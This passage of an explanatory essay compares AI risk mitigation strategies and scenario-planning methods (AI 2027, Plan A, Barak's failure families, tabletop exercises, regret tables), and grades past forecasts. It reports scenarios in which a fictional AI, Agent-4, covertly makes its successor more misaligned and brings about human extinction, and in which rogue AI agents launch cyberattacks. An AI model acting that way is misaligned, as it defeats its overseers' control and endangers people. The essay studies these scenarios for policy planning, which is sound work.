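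Another way to put alignment first is for researchers to make AI systems do what people want, and only then for everyone to work out how to keep humans from gradually losing influence as AI takes over more jobs and decisions. But that gradual loss of influence can interfere with alignment work. A government that feels it must beat a rival may press developers to launch before they have finished aligning their systems. Its leaders may think they are choosing freely when they are mostly responding to nationalism and competition. By then, people have already lost some control over AI's development, even though the AI isn't yet powerful enough to take over.

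### When one solution makes another problem worse

AI surveillance could help the police catch bioterrorists or people plotting a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could also help an authoritarian government find dissidents and stay in power. Better alignment has a similar drawback if the wrong people control the AI. In the happier ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, as Pethokoukis (2026) describes it, a committee of company and government officials controls superintelligence. The AI obeys them, so they could use it to hold on to power indefinitely.

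Computer hardware creates another conflict. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that cheap, powerful chips would let too many groups build superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. It suggests that it might be better if a few large companies kept leading hardware development, since regulators can watch them more easily. But this would speed up AI progress and give those companies more power.

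Suppose that misuse, misalignment and power concentration each have an independent 10% chance of causing a permanent disaster. (These numbers are also invented.) The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9^3, or 72.9%. If a government fights misuse with mass surveillance, it might cut that risk to 2% but double the risk from power concentration:

0.98 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 70.6%

Surveillance would almost eliminate the risk of misuse but make the world more dangerous overall. A narrower measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, might cut the risk of misuse only to 5% but raise the risk from power concentration to just 11%. The chance of avoiding all three disasters would then be about 76.1%. A government that considered only misuse would choose surveillance, even though screening is the better choice when the risks are considered together.

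The main argument for joint mitigation is that a long delay would leave time for both alignment and social adaptation. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group behind *AI 2027*, now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But setting a date doesn't ensure that anyone will be ready, and waiting until every problem is solved could take much longer. If three problems each have an independent 80% chance of being under control by 2040, there is only a 51% chance that all three will be.

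Dividing effort between problems can also delay the first solution. Suppose a group of researchers has three problems to solve, and each problem would take the whole group three years. If they work on one problem at a time, they solve the first after three years, the second after six and the third after nine. If they divide their time equally, they solve all three after nine years. Working in sequence is better here because people get two of the solutions earlier and the last one no later.

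An alignment researcher can't easily become a treaty negotiator or a vaccine specialist, so handling one risk at a time would leave most of them waiting. The case for sequential mitigation is therefore strongest when the risks require the same people or money, as when one safety team has to choose which faults to fix first.

A strict sequence is also reasonable when the first solution makes the later ones much easier and waiting doesn't rule out any options. Postponing most nanotechnology work until better AI exists probably meets these conditions. Postponing work on power concentration until alignment is solved doesn't, because someone could use aligned AI to seize power before that work began. Postponing work on misalignment until society has fully adapted isn't safe either, since developers may build superintelligence before then.

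A government that postpones a problem should decide in advance when to return to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a measurable sign that very rapid AI progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A government could commit to starting work on postponed problems at a lower figure, say 20%. This would leave some time for laws and treaties, though perhaps not enough if progress were very fast.

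Developers and regulators can also work on risks in sequence. They could put most of their staff on the most urgent one but still refuse to move to the next stage until every risk that matters for that stage is acceptably low. Before a three-month trial with security firms, they would need to consider theft, misuse and the model overstepping its instructions, but they wouldn't have to wait for a national plan for unemployment. Before letting AI run large parts of the army or the civil service, they would also need to make sure that no small group could use it to seize power.

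## How are scenarios used to compare the plans?

Planners use scenarios to compare staged and all-at-once releases because no country can try both under the same conditions. A scenario describes a course of events to help examine a plan, and planners can use one without claiming it is the most likely future. Writing a scenario can show what a plan depends on, such as an auditor noticing abuse or a rival agreeing to wait, but not how often those things happen.

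Planners can work backwards from a disaster or a success, write a story that branches at an important decision, combine the biggest uncertainties in a grid, or ask people to act out a crisis.

### Working back from a failure

Planners work back from an imagined failure by asking what could have caused it. They group the causes and look for measures against each group. Then they check whether a measure against one cause would make another worse.

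In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak assumes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and sorts the possible reasons into five families, which can overlap.

| Family | What goes wrong | What Barak would do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | People use AI to cause a disaster, such as a huge cyberattack or a pandemic | Help defenders against hackers at least as much as he tries to block hackers; limit help with pathogens to gain time |
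| Loss of control | AI takes power from people or harms them on a huge scale | Monitor models throughout training and use |
| Concentration of power | A few people take control of a democracy | Give overseers, the press and citizens strong AI |
| Geopolitical shift | Authoritarian countries gain power over democracies | Build more computing and energy capacity, and not only try to slow China down |
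| "Hot mess" | Many smaller failures combine | Improve safety, spread the benefits and avoid sudden swings in policy |

Barak then places the possible measures on an axis from control to distribution. Control means restricting who can use frontier models or read about the research behind them. Distribution means spreading the models widely and making their use by companies and governments more visible. He expects bad results at either extreme.

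Risks in the same family can call for different measures. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity because it makes bugs easy to fix, so he favours wide distribution there. He is less sure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology.

Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the cause will be a messy chain of events, like the First World War, which none of the countries involved had intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of all new models, so only the developers and the national security agencies can use the best ones. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side thinks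 it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

The restricted stage in this story has no condition for ending it, and nobody outside can see what the models are doing. Rivals therefore assume the worst, a harm of secrecy that a plan focused only on terrorists would miss. But Barak doesn't explore what happens if the government leaves the models open after the attack and the terrorists try again, and a fair comparison of the two plans would need both scenarios.

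The story has about eight steps. If each had a 50% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole story would have a 0.4% chance of happening. Barak can therefore believe that a hot mess is the most likely kind of disaster and that this particular story is very unlikely. Milder versions of some steps happened in 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and chose the first users of GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither restriction lasted.

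### Writing a story that branches

The best-known branching scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The group started from the present and wrote what they expected to happen in each period, based on trends, expert advice and practice exercises. When they reached a major decision, they wrote an ending for each choice.

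The decision is about Agent-4, a model that OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses internally. Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's research 50 times as fast, but the company can't tell whether it is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, Agent-4 makes sure its successor is even more misaligned, and the story ends in human extinction.

TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises the other ending, in which the government pools computing power and sends outside overseers and researchers into OpenBrain. The company switches to designs whose written reasoning people can follow, which makes it easier to catch misalignment as it appears. The resulting superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and officials, and the public gets access later.

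In both endings, the important events happen before release. A gate between approved partners and the public would come too late to stop Agent-4, so anyone who finds this scenario plausible should want a gate on internal deployment. The endings are little help in judging wide access, because the public has no comparable model in either one when OpenBrain makes its choice.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A detailed forecast is less likely to be true than a vague one, but it gives people specific claims to examine.

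The detail can also expose a weak policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests writing a story in which a policy succeeds and repeatedly asking "what happens next?" For example, a law that makes developers pay for harm might prevent some risky releases before Agent-4 exists. But OpenBrain would still have to choose between continuing to use a model it doesn't trust and letting its rival overtake it, and the law wouldn't make that choice easier.

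The essay's other test is whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody could do better by acting differently. Suppose a regulator allows 200 security firms to use a new model for six months. The firms may lobby to keep everyone else out for longer. A rival may launch a similar model after four months to win their customers, and the developer may use the time to build a stronger model for itself. A plan that leaves out all such responses probably assumes that people will ignore their own interests. One reader objected that political leaders often do, acting out of pride or on a whim. A scenario should allow for that too, but explicitly.

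### Crossing two uncertainties

A branching story follows only a few paths. To cover a wider range, planners can choose two important uncertainties, give each two possible values, and describe the world that results from each combination.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, builds five scenarios from the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers. Progress is either fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual. Development is either centralised under one dominant developer or spread among several competitors. Each scenario has two endings.

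CFG didn't build the matrix to compare release plans, but the same two uncertainties suggest different priorities for each combination.

| | One dominant developer | Several competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Outsiders need to check internal use, since the developer's lead could soon become permanent | A restricted stage is short unless the developers agree to wait together |
| Gradual progress | There is time for long trials, but access needs a date or a regulator to widen it | People can learn from wide use, and ordinary product rules may deal with many of the harms |

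A policy that works in only one cell depends on that scenario occurring. Widening access on a set date, for example, would help most in the bottom-left cell, but in the top-right cell rivals would probably widen access before that date.

A grid with two axes leaves out every other uncertainty, including whether alignment is hard. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office, GO-Science, combines six uncertainties. Even if each had only two values, there would be 64 combinations, and GO-Science developed five. It chose scenarios that were consistent and contrasted with one another, and left out any action by the British government so that officials could add a policy and see what changed. Because the five weren't chosen at random, doing well in four of them doesn't mean a plan has an 80% chance of success.

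### Acting out a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, the organisers write a crisis scenario and give each player a role. The players decide what to do, the facilitator tells them what happens as a result, and they decide again. Afterwards the organisers look for choices that surprised them or that came up in many sessions.

*Intelligence Rising* is a game about the race to build radically transformative AI. Its designers started with a free-form exercise in 2018 and added firmer rules the next year. Players run countries such as China, or developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. According to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), the designers hoped the game would teach players and reveal plausible futures and important decisions.

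Gruetzemacher, Avin and their colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games played over nearly four years. In these games, races between the players were destabilising, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep intact. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

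These findings are relevant to any restricted stage that depends on rivals waiting. They also suggest including theft of the model in every plan, because one theft can start a race even when access is narrow. But they come from interviews with the game's three lead facilitators, who also helped develop it, rather than from an experiment comparing different rules. The designers' beliefs about AI races could have influenced both the game and what the facilitators noticed.

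RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players act as the president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. They must work out what the attack means for the country and recommend a response. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, which works out at about 13 people per session.

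The players may include the people who would handle a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. If an official discovers during an exercise that nobody knows whom to call about a rogue model, they can fix that before a real incident.

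Such sessions are much less useful for prediction, which Girven says is not their purpose. RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times. Even if all four groups had made the same choice, the true share of similar groups that would make it could be as low as 47%, since at that share all four would make it about 5% of the time (0.47^4). A real president would also have more than two hours to decide and far more to lose.

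Organisers could learn more about release plans by changing only one thing between sessions. They could randomly assign half the groups to a crisis in which only approved partners have the model, and the other half to the same crisis with wide access. If the groups with wide access found the attackers sooner because more defenders could help, that would at least be a reason to look for the same effect in real incidents.

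### Working back from a success

Planners can also describe a future they want and ask what would have to happen first. They repeat the question for each answer until they reach a step that people could start today.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents *Plan A*, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, explains the plot's unusual rule that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and try to cheat if it would benefit them.

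The two countries first find the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The authors think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a secret project with the other 1.5% would take about 67 years to do one year of the whole industry's work. The project could save time by copying published research, but the authors still expect it to need more than a decade to become decisive.

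Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, monitor them with other AI systems, and use them to work on alignment. Around 2040, if the alignment problem seems solved, governments give aligned AI control of the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

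*Plan A* therefore stages capability much more strictly than access. People anywhere can use whatever the ceiling allows, and Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Barak, who usually worries that safety plans will restrict access to a chosen few, praised this part. The plan does ban open weights. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* discusses whether the ban and the monitoring could lead to mass surveillance, and in it a defender of the plan replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban.

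The authors wanted the US and China to agree to a pause, but working backwards, they realised that the technology for checking it mostly didn't exist. They added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it. They also noticed that chips would pile up during a long delay, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be even faster. Their solution is to let each side disable the other's new data centres, or to build them in other countries where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. The US would build in Mongolia, and China would build in Canada. One critic doubted that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres put there because they would be easy to attack.

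The delay can't last forever because the deal might collapse, a secret project might succeed, or cheaper chips might let small groups build dangerous AI. Alexander points out that New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. Barak adds that a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and inspectors would have to detect this without reading everyone's conversations.

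*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026) collects other objections. Richard Ngo, who advised on the plan, calls its approach "selective optimism" because readers can't easily tell which events are recommendations and which are there for realism. Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects people and AI working together on alignment to reach wrong answers. He would prefer a complete shutdown, though he thinks an attempt at *Plan A* might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to order one. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the whole story implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, the plan would require very large sacrifices to avoid a small danger.

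In Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he and his co-authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt something like *Plan A*. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. Together, these estimates imply only a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid a catastrophe. The plan could still be worth pursuing if the alternatives are worse, as Kokotajlo believes they are.

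Parts of it don't need a treaty. For example, Kokotajlo suggests that a government could require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. That would limit the developer's head start, whatever the government's plan for outside access.

The table compares what the main stories assume.

| Scenario | Stages | Access | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak's hot mess | After an attack, the government stops general release, with no gate for resuming it | Developers and national security agencies | Almost none from outside |
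| *AI 2027*, race | The developer uses each model to build the next | The strongest model stays inside the company | Too weak to stop the company |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The company rebuilds its AI on safer designs before public release | The company, officials and outside researchers first | A committee of company leaders and officials |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Two countries raise a shared ceiling, then pause for years | Everyone can use the models, but nobody can download them | Countries inspect each other's data centres, and companies publish their research |

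### Comparing plans by regret

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends judging each strategy across several plausible futures when nobody can reliably predict which will happen. One way to do this is to calculate regret. The regret of a plan in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the plans would have had there:

regret = loss − smallest loss in that future

A planner who wants to avoid a terrible mistake finds each plan's greatest regret and chooses the plan for which it is smallest.

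This example uses invented losses, from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst). Narrow access means a long restricted stage with few users. Audited widening means a staged release with an outside audit at each gate. In one of the three futures, criminals could use the model to do great harm. In another, the people who hold the model abuse it, and in the third, the model is less capable than people feared. Regrets are in brackets.

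| Plan | Dangerous misuse | Abuse by the holders | Mild capabilities | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | 2 (0) | 9 (8) | 4 (4) | 8 |
| Audited widening | 4 (2) | 4 (3) | 2 (2) | 3 |
| All-at-once release | 9 (7) | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 7 |

Audited widening isn't the best plan in any of the three futures, but it is never far from the best, so its greatest regret is lower than that of either other plan. This result depends on the audits working. If they let the model reach criminals and give everyone a false sense of security, the loss from audited widening under dangerous misuse might be 10 instead of 4. The greatest regrets would then be 8 for narrow access, 8 for audited widening and 7 for all-at-once release. All-at-once release would be the best choice, as it is whenever the loss from audited widening under misuse is above 9.

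This method also ignores how likely each future is. If all three are equally likely and the audits work, audited widening and all-at-once release both have an average loss of about 3.3, and narrow access has an average loss of 5. If dangerous misuse has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, the averages are 3.5 for audited widening, 4.25 for narrow access and 4.75 for all-at-once release. With those probabilities, audited widening has the lowest average loss only if the audits fail less than a quarter of the time.

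The choice of futures can matter just as much. If a planner leaves out dangerous misuse, all-at-once release has no regret. Adding a future like the race in *AI 2027*, in which the AI takes over before any release, doesn't change the comparison, because all three plans have the same terrible loss and so none has any regret. The table would then hide the biggest danger, because none of the plans deals with internal deployment. A planner who notices the same large loss in every row should look for another plan.

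### Why a vivid story can mislead

Adding a detail to a story often makes it feel more probable, although the detail can't make it so. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the US and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, even though a break in relations after an invasion would also count as the event the first group was judging.

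The AI Futures Project warns of this effect and recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. It also notes that a story doesn't show which details its authors are sure about or which ones the ending depends on.

Scenario authors choose which futures to write about, and they often know one another's work. CFG had outside experts comment on its drafts, but it also gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. If CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* both describe a fast race, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be. Authors can also overlook the same possibility. One reader pointed out that in *Plan A* the American government never takes over the AI companies, even though it might have the legal power and a strong political motive to do so.

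### How accurate scenarios have been

Few scenarios contain predictions definite enough to check, but Kokotajlo's do. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Alexander praises in *Introducing AI 2027* as right about almost everything. He predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI-written propaganda that he expected did not happen.

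In early 2026 the *AI 2027* team checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. They scored each measurable prediction by pace, where 100% means events moved as fast as in the story and 50% means half as fast. For example, in the story the leading company's value rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion by October, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

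AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with each category of prediction weighted equally. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but AI Futures Project considers that a worse guide because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
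| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead of the top American company over the others | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score rose from 72% by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Revenue has continued to exceed the scenario's figures. In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

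METR tracks the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 104% of what the forecasting model had implied, but only 66% of what the published graph showed, and the graph's curve contained an error. People who saw the graph and people who ran the model would therefore disagree about whether the forecast was right.

If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the change from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

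This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but other forecasters did similarly well and made some of the same mistakes. Participants in a survey about 2025 also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified (they predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%) and underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make bolder forecasts about benchmarks. Someone who expected AI to remain a normal technology could also have predicted in 2025 that sales and coding scores would rise.

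The grading doesn't show which of *AI 2027*'s endings is more likely. Both follow the same story through 2025, so correct predictions about that year support them equally. They differ over whether OpenBrain slows down, whether its AI is aligned and who controls it afterwards, and events in 2025 tested none of this. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can yet grade a claim that a model is aligned as they would grade a coding score, since the model may not have had an opportunity to do something terrible.

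The smaller lead in the table matters for the endings because a company with a nine-month lead can pause for six months and stay ahead, while one with a two-month lead can't. If companies remain that close, the slowdown ending is harder to reach without an agreement or a government order.

Another reader noticed that the public seemed to get new coding models only about a month after the companies did. *AI 2027* had led the reader to expect a gap of at least four months, so this suggested a long, secret internal stage was becoming less likely. Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public.
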